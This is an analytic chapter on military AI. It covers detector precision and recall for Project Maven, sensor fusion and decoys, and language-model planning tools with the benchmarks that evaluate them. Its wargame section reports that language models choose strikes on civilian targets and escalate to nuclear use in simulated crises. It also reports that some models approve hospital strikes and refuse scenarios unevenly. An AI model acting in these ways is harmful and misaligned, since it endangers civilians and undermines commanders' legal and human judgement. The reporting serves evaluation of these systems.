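The detector then processes the same pictures without the labels and predicts boxes and classes. The training software adds a penalty for each misplaced box and another for each object whose correct class got a low probability, then adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the total. After many rounds, the detector can return a location, a class and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each object it finds in a new picture. Until someone has checked the detector's calibration, the score can't be assumed to be the probability that a detection is correct,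 because only 70 percent of the boxes scored 0.9, for example, might be right.

Objects in satellite images are hard to find because they take up so little of the picture. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth says a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the view of an airport camera that checks faces, while an object in a satellite image may fill two hundred-thousandths of one percent. His figure is deliberately inexact, but in an image covering 10 kilometres by 10 kilometres it would equal 20 square metres, about the size of one lorry.

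Small objects also complicate test scoring. Testers commonly count an object as found if the detector's box and the analyst's box overlap by at least half of their combined area. At half a metre per pixel, a lorry is about 16 pixels long and 5 wide. If the detector's box is shifted by one metre along both the lorry's length and its width, the overlap is only 36 percent and the lorry counts as missed, although anyone looking at the screen would see that the detector had found it. The same shift on a ship 200 metres long and 30 wide leaves a 93 percent overlap. Two detectors' scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same rule and similar objects.

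### Missed launchers and false alarms

Suppose a set of images shows 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. The software raises an alert whenever a vehicle's "launcher" score is above a threshold the user chooses. At a medium threshold, the software flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles. That makes 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, or 585 in all.

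recall = launchers flagged ÷ all launchers = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

A detector that "finds 90 percent of launchers" can thus be wrong in about 85 alerts out of 100. There are 99 other vehicles for every launcher, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the launchers do. A different threshold changes both numbers, as these invented figures show:

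| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A low threshold makes sense for warning pilots about air defence sites, because a false warning leads to a detour but a missed site may lead to the pilot's death. In the Iran war, AI tools moved threat intelligence into cockpits in two to three seconds, down from 20 to 30 minutes, according to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Conley said he had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft, but gave no numbers and no rate of false warnings. When the alert may lead to an attack, a false alarm can kill people who have nothing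 to do with the war, and none of the three thresholds in the table is nearly good enough by itself.

Even a precision of 15 percent is useful for searching. An analyst can check 585 vehicles instead of 10,000 and still see 90 of the 100 launchers. But the checking takes time. US Army leaders hope that units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Checking the 585 alerts at that pace would take 35 minutes, or 3.6 seconds each, while spending five minutes on each would take almost 49 hours.

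Accuracy, the figure that officials and journalists quote most, can hide all of this. The detector in the example classifies 95 percent of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never raises an alert would score 99 percent, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles are not launchers.

The same detector's precision also varies from place to place. If half of the vehicles were launchers, as they might be on a training range, it would be right in 95 percent of its alerts. Good results in an exercise are therefore weak evidence of how precise the detector would be in a city. The same arithmetic underlies an argument that Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, heard from people planning for a war in the Pacific. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, she describes their view that commercial ships would have had time to leave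 a declared zone, so almost everything still in it would be hostile and a cruder algorithm would be good enough. The argument depends on civilians having left, which the detector cannot check. Some might be unable to leave, for example because their fishing boat's engine had broken.

### Adding a second sensor

A camera cannot see through cloud, but radar can, and an infrared sensor detects heat in the dark. Maven takes in data from all three, and can add social media posts and the locations of mobile phones.

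To combine two reports, software first gives each detection map coordinates. Maven's early team used a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur for this, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The software then has to decide whether the two reports are about the same object, which is difficult. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes, so a two-minute-old radar report could belong to any of several lorries on the road. If the software makes a wrong match, it attributes evidence about one vehicle to another.

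Combining sensor reports can greatly improve precision if the reports are matched correctly. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the image detector, its errors are independent, and an alert requires both sensors. Both flag 81 of the 100 launchers (90 percent of 90) but only about 25 of the other vehicles (5 percent of 495). Precision rises from 15 percent to about 77 percent.

The odds calculation used for the driver's report about the yard gives the same result. Before any alert, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. An alert is 18 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (90 ÷ 5), so one alert raises the odds to 18 to 99, and a second independent alert raises them to 324 to 99.

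However, when both sensors must alert, the pair misses 19 launchers, while one sensor alone missed 10. If an alert from either sensor were enough, they would miss only one launcher, but there would be 965 false alarms and precision would drop to 9 percent. With yes-or-no alerts like these, each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Software that combines the two sensors' scores instead can reduce both, because a strong score from one can make up for a weak score from the other. The user still has to choose a threshold for the combined score.

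The gain in precision depends on the two sensors making errors independently. Suppose an old record wrongly lists a haulage depot as a missile base, and the software behind both sensors uses such records to decide whether a long vehicle is a launcher. In the extreme case, the second sensor repeats every alert from the first. Precision is still 15 percent, with 90 of 585 alerts correct, but the screen now shows two sources for each alert. Even if only one false alarm in five has a cause that affects both sensors, and the rest are independent, precision is about 41 percent instead of 77.

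Sensors can make the same error even when their reports come from different records. Two detectors trained on the same analysts' labels will tend to repeat those analysts' mistakes. A camera and a radar on one drone both rely on its navigation system, so if an enemy feeds it a false position, both will put a launcher in the same wrong place. Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI told a conference panel that false data a system trusts is worse than no signal, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Repeated video frames of one misleading shadow should not count as separate pieces of evidence either. Anyone combining reports needs to know why each sensor might be wrong, and the number of sources does not show that.

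### Snow, new equipment and decoys

A detector learns whatever patterns in the pictures go with a label, and these can include the background. If every tank in the training pictures stands on sand, the detector may come to rely partly on the contrast between tank and sand. It can then miss a tank in snow that a person would recognise at once.

Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the detectors US officers in Europe were using were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The officers gathered more satellite pictures and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight. Retraining on pictures of the long column of tanks outside Kyiv helped, and the detectors began to find objects.

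Changes in the weather alone can make an algorithm perform worse. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors, describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as conditions shifted. It still worked, and they got the developers to improve it for different kinds of weather. The corps was working in 90-day cycles of development and testing at the time, with the developers close at hand. A unit without that access might notice the same decline and have nobody to call. A gradual decline is also easy to miss if nobody keeps checking the results against images that people have labelled.

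A new sensor can disrupt a detector as much as new terrain can. Satellite images show a ship from above, images from a low-flying drone show its side, and radar records reflections that look nothing like a photograph. Maven's developers tried to adapt detectors from satellite images to drone cameras and gave them a huge amount of data on Chinese warships. When officials showed the result to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025, the algorithms could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer. Installing them on several types of drone was also difficult, and late delivery and infighting made it harder.

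New equipment causes a different kind of error. An ordinary detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it either misses a new launcher that is not on the list or labels it as something similar, possibly with a high score. The remedy is to label new pictures and retrain the detector. Whitworth said that NGA has a field system called GAMBLER that lets troops create a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. Fast retraining is valuable in a war, but it leaves little time to find out what the new model gets wrong.

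Decoys work because a detector responds to appearance. In the first of the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, in 2020, soldiers used satellite pictures and algorithms to find an inflatable tank at a base in North Carolina, and passed its position to a Marine missile unit. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* rightly counts this as a success, because the inflatable tank was the practice target. In a war, firing on the same detection would waste a missile. A cheap decoy has no warm engine, so an infrared sensor might expose it, but a decoy with a heater inside could look real in both satellite and infrared images.

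These accounts show that detectors fail when conditions change, and that retraining helps. They come mostly from interviews, and none gives precision and recall before and after a change, so a commander can't use them to estimate how much worse a detector will perform in the next place it is used.

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, may help with the problem of the fixed list. A user could describe a new launcher in words, or ask what has changed in a yard since last week. But these models usually answer in sentences, which makes it hard to set a threshold, and a fluent description can include a detail that is not in the picture. NGA's 2024 plans for approving models covered generative AI as well as conventional detectors, and by May 2025 the agency was starting to train the best industry models on its own reports. A year later its deputy director, Brett Markham, said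 the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch, SpaceWatch.Global reports. In the war with Iran, according to Manson, Claude sped up the steps that came after targets were found in the pictures, but language models were not used to find them.

### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

The accuracy figure that people usually quote for Maven comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises. In tests, Maven got about 60 percent of its identifications right, compared with 84 percent for the 18th Airborne Corps' human analysts. The training pictures were mainly of deserts, and Maven did worse in other places. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg report, dates her research visit to the corps to about 2023. The figure therefore describes detectors from well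 before the Iran campaign, and because the developers have retrained them since, it does not show how accurate Maven was in February 2026. There seems to be no public figure for that date.

It is also unclear what the 60 percent measures. It seems to be recall, but the summary gives no false alarm rate. In the launcher example, a detector with 60 percent recall that wrongly flagged one in a thousand other vehicles would have a precision of 86 percent, which would make it valuable even though it missed 40 percent of launchers. If it wrongly flagged one in ten, its precision would be 6 percent and it would be nearly useless.

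Analysts may still have done better with Maven than without it, even though it scored 60 percent to their 84. If both figures are recall and the two miss objects independently, an analyst and a detector working together would find about 94 percent (100 minus 40 percent of 16). The real gain would be smaller, because some objects, such as those under camouflage nets, are hard for both.

Trajectory Magazine repeats an older, higher figure from Defense One, which reported that a week into Maven's first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. The early version worked on drone video and the later test involved other objects and sensors, so the difference does not show that Maven got worse. Early users also had more trouble with the software than the 80 percent figure suggests. Manson told Hendrix that in Somalia it assessed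 each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off, and that it flagged everything. The analysts soon stopped using it, and returned to it only after someone who understood their work joined them and helped to adjust it.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) investigated Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm or improved targeting. Civilian deaths rose, but this does not establish that the software was to blame, since President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017. The rise does count against the claim that better detection automatically protects civilians.

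### What NGA checks and discloses

In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of the year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, and reported that their delay had shrunk by 80 percent. Speed does help commanders. Stanley said at a conference in September 2026 that those who used to wait hours for new satellite pictures now get them within minutes with the detections already marked, according to Defense One. But if a detector's error rates stay the same, making it faster only delivers its false alarms sooner. Whitworth did give an error figure for a different job, sorting messages to ships, where automation had cut data-entry errors by 35 percent. A similar figure for Maven's detections would be far more informative than the reduction in delay.

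The agency has a procedure for approving models, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. When it launched the pilot, Whitworth said that a wrong identification might end in "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of which was in use in Maven. In 2026 it ran a campaign for industry's computer vision models until 21 July.

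NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of the procedures a developer uses to build and test a model. This is useful because a sloppy test can make any model look good. But a user cannot learn from accreditation how often the model is wrong in snow, or how many launchers were in the test.

NGA also labels its automated products. A border around each one reads "machine-generated GEOINT", and a small table shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both, as Whitworth describes in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Software fills in the table for each product. A commander can see from the label that no analyst has looked at the picture, but the label is useful only if it stays with the detection when someone copies it into a target record. A commander would learn more from a line such as "in past pictures of similar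 terrain, 15 of 100 alerts like this one were right".

### From an object to a lawful target

Maven's breakthrough in Somalia came when an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson says this won over even some of the project's own sceptics. But the algorithm's output did not show whether the person was a fighter or a herder hiding from the fighting. The developers were also debating whether to mark people with a box or a coloured blob, because a blob could cover a weapon on someone's shoulder. Seeing a weapon would help analysts tell fighters from herders, but it would not be conclusive where herders also carry rifles.

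In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, recognition and legal judgement are separate steps. Probasco describes participants finding, identifying and locating possible targets, then filtering the list down to the lawful ones before assigning anyone to fire. A detector helps with recognition, but the filtering depends on what an object is used for, when, and what is around it, all of which the law of armed conflict obliges attackers to check.

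An image may not show whether a target can lawfully be attacked. A lorry that carried missiles on Monday may look the same when it carries flour on Thursday. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but its crew may be surrendering, or a family may be sheltering in the house beside it. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike areas in blue, but a school still recorded as a barracks may have no outline, and a better object detector will not fix that error.

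Using or avoiding the word "target" can also obscure who made the judgement. Manson says that when US officers passed locations to Ukraine in 2022, they called them "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. This left the legal judgement to the Ukrainians, who sometimes decided to fire within seconds of the American detection.

NGA uses the term "positive identification" for telling a decision-maker how confident it is that something is an enemy and not a civilian. Whitworth says the authority to make that identification belongs to the president, the defence secretary and those to whom they delegate it. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, describes a similar division in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). AI handles the volume and the patterns, and people ask what the patterns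 mean. To answer that question about the eight lorries, an analyst would need to know who drives them, what they delivered yesterday and whether anyone sleeps in the warehouse.

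## Drafting and comparing plans for commanders

A commander with a good assessment of the eight lorries still has to decide what to do about them. Suppose the commander has to get a supply convoy along the coast road, past the warehouse yard, by tomorrow evening. Armies plan such tasks in roughly the same order, and a language model can help at each step.

| Step | In the warehouse case | Where a model can help |
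|---|---|---|
| Mission | Get the convoy past the yard by tomorrow evening with little risk to civilians | Draft the statement from higher orders and list what they leave unclear |
| Options | Coast road with drones watching the yard, inland road, or a delay | Draft several quickly, perhaps including one the staff missed |
| Comparison | Arrival time, fuel, danger to the convoy and to residents | Criticise each option and explain figures that other software calculates |
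| Decision | The commander picks one | Answer questions about the evidence |
| Orders | Who moves when, and who watches the yard | Draft the orders and check that they match the chosen plan |

A plan is worth a commander's consideration if it passes four tests, which were included in the instructions for COA-GPT, an early planning model (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable for the objective, and clearly different from the other plans. A language model is most useful for the last two tests, which are largely questions of meaning. The commander has to judge what cost is acceptable. Feasibility depends on calculation, where a language model working alone is weakest. COA-GPT was instructed to explain why each plan was feasible, but a model can write a convincing explanation for a plan that will not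 work.

### Joining a language model to a solver

Suppose the coast road plan needs drones to watch the yard continuously for 24 hours. A drone can stay over the yard for six hours, then needs another six to fly home, refuel and return. A model that divides 24 by 6 might write that one drone can do the job in four flights. That sounds plausible, but it would leave the yard unwatched for half the day.

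Current models usually get a sum this small right. Real plans are harder because hundreds of such limits affect one another, including limits on fuel, crew rest, runway space and any drone that two plans both rely on. A language model writes a plan one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the tenth line accounts for the fuel used in the third.

A solver is an optimiser that handles such limits exactly, once somebody has written the problem as variables, constraints and a goal. A language model can do that translation. For two drones and four six-hour shifts, let x(d, s) be 1 if drone d covers shift s and 0 if it does not:

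every shift has a drone: x(1, s) + x(2, s) ≥ 1

no drone covers two shifts in a row: x(d, s) + x(d, s + 1) ≤ 1

goal: as few flights as possible

The solver finds that the drones must take turns and that four flights are enough. If the staff then reserve one drone for the convoy, the solver can prove that no plan meets the constraints. The language model can explain this to the commander and present two options, accepting gaps in the watch or borrowing another drone.

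*Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025), a survey of work on planning with limited resources, describes a loop in which a language model formulates the problem, software tests the formulation, and the model fixes what fails. Early systems only translated text into equations. According to *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026), some later systems also use the solver's feasibility result as a reward in training.

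The solver guarantees only that a plan satisfies the equations it was given. If the commander says "watch the yard until the convoy has passed" and the model writes "until 18:00", the solver will return a valid plan that ends the watch too early if the convoy is late. The model should therefore list the constraints in plain words before the solver runs, so that an officer can check a dozen lines instead of a finished plan.

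Another practical drawback of solvers is that people have to build a mathematical model by hand for each new kind of problem. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), the language model instead extracts constraints from a commander's stated strategy, and these limit a search through the possible moves. This method is more flexible and tolerates moderate errors in the constraints.

Many plans also depend on what an opponent does, so staffs test them in simulations. *IFPV* (2026) combines language models that interpret the commander's intent and draft a plan, software that checks the hard constraints, and a simulated opponent that tests the plan. Mission success was 19.4 percent higher and average cost 41.7 percent lower than with a language model that planned in a single step. This is good evidence for adding checks, but the comparison was with an unaided model, not a trained staff. A plan may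 also succeed in simulation only because the simulated enemy reacts badly.

Someone then has to interpret the simulation results. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had models write reports on 50 simulated battles. The models called separate programs for calculations such as hit rates. On one type of report, three human markers gave the best model 8.3 out of 10 when it worked in steps with these programs, and 6.4 when it wrote everything from one prompt. A fifth of each mark was for layout, so the gap does not measure accuracy alone.

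### From a video game to the Air Force's experiments

COA-GPT used GPT-4 Turbo, with extracts from military doctrine in its prompt, to plan an attack across a river in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army's research laboratory, generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The game gave ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and took away ten for each friendly unit lost or pulled back over a bridge.

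The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent less on average than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. But it needed help from Goecks and Waytowich, who gave it two fixed pieces of advice after its first draft. One was to send most of the ground force in two groups towards the enemy artillery. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert and the earlier AI methods. That may be because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the others could react throughout the battle. The enemy mostly stayed in fixed positions, so the game hardly tested the plans against an opponent who adapts.

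The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments of 2025 tested planning tools alongside military staff. The Air Force reported that tools in the first experiment made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said that the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that this is about 400 times faster per plan.

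Officials described the quality of these plans differently. Claude said that not all of them would work and that the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. But the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts may be correct, because software that matches the staff can still make many mistakes if the staff do too.

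The official account also reports that 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to find them. Generating plans this quickly is useful only if software can discard most of the bad ones before anyone reads them.

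In the third experiment, in September 2025, staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were workable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, according to Henley (2026) in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress with unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for the software to read. Generating courses of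 action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage. The simulation could not fully model weather, so people announced closed airfields and delays by hand. This limitation matters given the previous experiment's mistake about sensors and weather. If errors are independent, a tool whose plans are workable 97 percent of the time will still produce at least one unworkable plan in about a quarter of ten-plan batches (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

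The experiment suggests that a tool with clean data can outperform tired people on unfamiliar problems, which are common in war. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had been sceptical, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three tools into one process. The first recommends possible actions against a target, the second ranks the means of carrying them out, and the third adds the supporting forces. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still going on, and he gave no accuracy figures (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Accuracy matters more once the tools are joined, because the third will build a detailed plan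 around any mistake in the first. In July the Air Force held another experiment on recommending actions and generating plans (Air Combat Command, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, 2026).

### Contradictory reports, legal limits and long orders

Real headquarters rarely get reports as tidy as those in DASH. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models proposed a course of action for each scenario and received a total score from 0 to 1 for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting friendly troops.

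The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.84. It scored 0.74 with 40 percent of the information missing, but only 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced the same share. The models tended to base their plans on one version of events and leave out the other. For instance, if one report puts the lorries in the yard and another on the road, a plan may treat the first as fact and never mention the second. A planning system should therefore show an analyst the conflicting reports before it drafts anything.

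Li and colleagues also measured how often the recommendations obeyed the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 percent of cases. The three smallest models, which can run on a laptop, complied in only 31 to 38.5 percent, and some of their plans approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning hospitals' legal protection. Compressing the models to save memory lowered compliance further. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent.

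These figures are a serious warning for a unit that wants a local planning model in case the enemy jams its link. They do not rule one out, because the three models had no special military training and were about half the size of SALUTE's. But SALUTE's exam did not test plans of this kind, so a good score on military knowledge would not show that a model can plan well.

Most violations seemed to happen because the model failed to identify that a rule applied. When Li and colleagues had five of the models reason before answering, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points and the quality of the plans barely changed. They suggest instructing models to list three legal constraints before recommending anything, which takes almost no effort. Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less often.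 The three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region.

Military lawyers wrote the marking checklists, but three of the nine models tested did the marking, including the one that came first. Claude's legal verdicts matched the experts' in 25 of 27 sampled scenarios, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. Nobody ran the written plans in a simulation, so a plan with impossible timing could still have earned marks for timing.

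Planning also requires staff to combine maps with long written orders. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this, using 60 expert-written questions about one training scenario. Each model had to find the right files, read the orders and inspect the maps by itself. GPT-4o answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 52 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 27 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 22 percent.

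The oldest model, GPT-4o, unexpectedly scored highest. Palnitkar and colleagues stopped each attempt after ten steps to limit costs, and the newer models often used up their steps describing what they were about to do. On the 20 hardest questions, GPT-4o went straight to the files and got 15 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right. The scores therefore depend heavily on the step limit and are weak evidence of how well current models read maps. The benchmark's best idea is to include missions that cannot succeed with the forces available, which test whether a model recognises the problem. A planning assistant that never reports that a mission is impossible is dangerous, however good its other plans are, but Palnitkar and colleagues publish no separate score for these questions.

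### Unlawful choices and escalation in simulated crises

A model that recommends lawful plans in single scenarios may behave differently as a crisis goes on. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in simulated air conflicts between six invented countries. Each model ran 30 simulations, playing all six countries itself in each one. A simulation lasted 14 turns, and each turn the model chose up to three actions per country from a list of 30. The actions ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes, including five strikes on purely civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

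| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use sites per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Dual-use sites, such as power stations and railways, serve both civilians and the military, so a strike on one may or may not be lawful. The three models did not differ reliably on strikes on dual-use sites, but Llama 3.1 was clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 on strikes on civilian targets.

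Gemini's 27 civilian strikes all fell in about five of its 30 simulations, and for all three models, a simulation with any civilian strikes had about five on average. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they made any civilian strikes in a simulation, and much less in how many they made once they had started. Five simulations with Gemini would have had about a 40 percent chance of showing no civilian strikes. The models' choices also became more harmful over time. Drinkall used three real attacks to estimate the civilian deaths expected from a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

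Drinkall adapted the simulation from one that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024 to study escalation. Their version simulated eight countries and tested five models. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in.

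One objection is that the prompts and rules of such games produce these results. A real staff would not put a refugee camp on a list of possible targets. The models may also respond as if the exercise were fiction, in which a crisis is supposed to get worse, and they have no lawyers or allies to restrain them. Payne's results support part of this objection, because GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated far more readily when the game had a deadline. In Drinkall's simulations, moving the same crisis from the South China Sea to the Middle East raised Gemini's dual-use strikes by 82 percent.

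But Drinkall's three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain those differences. The list of actions did not force their choices either. If the countries had acted at random, each simulation would have had about 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama avoided most of them. Sensitivity to prompts is also a problem in practice, because somebody has to write the prompt and action list for a real planning system, and real crises have deadlines.

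These games are therefore useful for comparing models and for finding conditions that make them reckless. They can't predict how often a headquarters would go to war on a model's advice, because a staff and a commander would decide whether to act on it. A 95 percent rate of nuclear use in a game is not an estimate of the risk in a real crisis, but it does suggest that a planning tool should always offer a way to de-escalate, because a model may not propose one unprompted.

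### What the commander should see

Planning software often gives each option a single score, which can hide the most important choice. Suppose the coast road scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for safety, and the inland road scores 4 and 9. If *w* is the weight given to speed, the totals are:

coast road = 9w + 5(1 − w)

inland road = 4w + 9(1 − w)

The two totals are equal when *w* is 4/9, or about 44 percent. The software recommends the coast road if speed counts for 50 percent and the inland road if it counts for 40 percent, so a change that few commanders would notice reverses the advice. In one solver that *Constraints-of-Thought* used for comparison, the language model set the weights after reading the commander's intent. A commander would learn more from being told that "the coast road is better only if speed counts for more than 44 percent" than from seeing two totals. Some requirements,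 such as lawfulness, should not be part of a weighted score, because greater speed cannot make up for breaking the law.

The screen should also list the assumptions that would change the choice if they were wrong. The coast road plan may depend on the convoy leaving on time and both drones being fit to fly. The staff can test each assumption by rerunning the solver with a two-hour delay or a single drone. If the plan fails with one drone, the commander should know before approving it.

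A short list of rejected plans, each with the constraint that ruled it out, would let the commander question that constraint and perhaps remove it. For example, a solver rejects a plan that needs three drones when the staff have two, but the commander could ask a neighbouring unit for another. Ohlund made a related point about authority when he said that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation but should still prepare it as an option for the general.

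A model can easily lose dissent when it combines several officers' comments into one summary. If the intelligence officer thinks the lorries carry food, that view should appear under the officer's name, with the evidence and the effect on each plan. The "Chief Skeptic" proposed for intelligence work could add its own objections, but they should stay separate from the officers' views. The commander can ask an officer what an objection is based on, whereas a model asked the same question may simply produce another plausible reason.

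### When every plan follows one doctrine

A large set of plans may contain very few distinct ideas. Ten departure times, ten vehicle orders and three routes make 300 combinations, but a commander would probably regard them as three plans at most. A count like DASH's 6,000 solutions is therefore a poor measure of how many real choices the staff had.

Doctrine can narrow the range of plans further. COA-GPT's prompt described six forms of manoeuvre, such as a flank attack, along with standard offensive and defensive tasks. Its instructions also required a command for every friendly unit and listed only two commands, both of which involved fighting any enemy in the way. The system had no command for keeping a unit in reserve and no way to suggest waiting or negotiating. Goecks and Waytowich needed a narrow set of commands to run the game, but a headquarters that copied the design would have the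 same limits.

Training can have a similar effect that is harder to see. A model trained mostly on American manuals, as SALUTE's was, learns the plans those manuals describe and the words they use. It then becomes less likely to propose options from another tradition, or from none. *WARBENCH* provides indirect evidence for this. Every model did best in conventional wars between states, which Li and colleagues attribute to training text full of well-documented wars and formal doctrine. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 in those wars and 0.75 in hybrid conflicts, which mix military force with less open methods. But these were general models, and hybrid conflicts may simply be harder. An experiment to test the effect would have to compare the range of plans one model produces before and after doctrinal training.

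Doctrine lets units that have never met work together, and a plan that ignores it may confuse the people who have to carry it out. But using doctrine too early in planning risks making the plans predictable, because an adversary can read the same public manuals and could even run the same open-weight model to guess which plans its opponent will consider. A staff could first ask for options from a general model without the manuals, or from one that has an ally's manuals, and then check them against its own doctrine. It could also have one officer write a plan by hand before anyone looks at the model's.

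## Testing a system before it is used

Suppose a headquarters wants one system to help with the warehouse yard and hundreds of sites like it. The system marks vehicles in pictures, finds reports that mention them and recommends how to describe each site in the target database. Before relying on it, the headquarters needs to know how often the system is wrong, in which situations, and whether staff notice the errors. A sensible sequence of tests starts with quick trials on prepared cases and moves on to slower ones on real work.

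| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and the harm from each error | Which mistakes matter most, and how many are acceptable | Whether the system stays within those limits |
| Test the model alone | How often it is right on prepared cases | How it copes with late, missing or contradictory data |
| Test it with real data flows | Faults in the feeds, searches and links around the model | Whether people use the output well |
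| Test it with its users under time pressure | How good the combined decisions of people and system are | How people behave after months of routine |
| Run it in parallel with existing practice | How it compares with current methods on today's cases | Its effect on decisions, since nobody acts on its output |
| Monitor it in use | Whether its performance is changing | Mistakes that nobody ever discovers |

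### From a written claim to daily use

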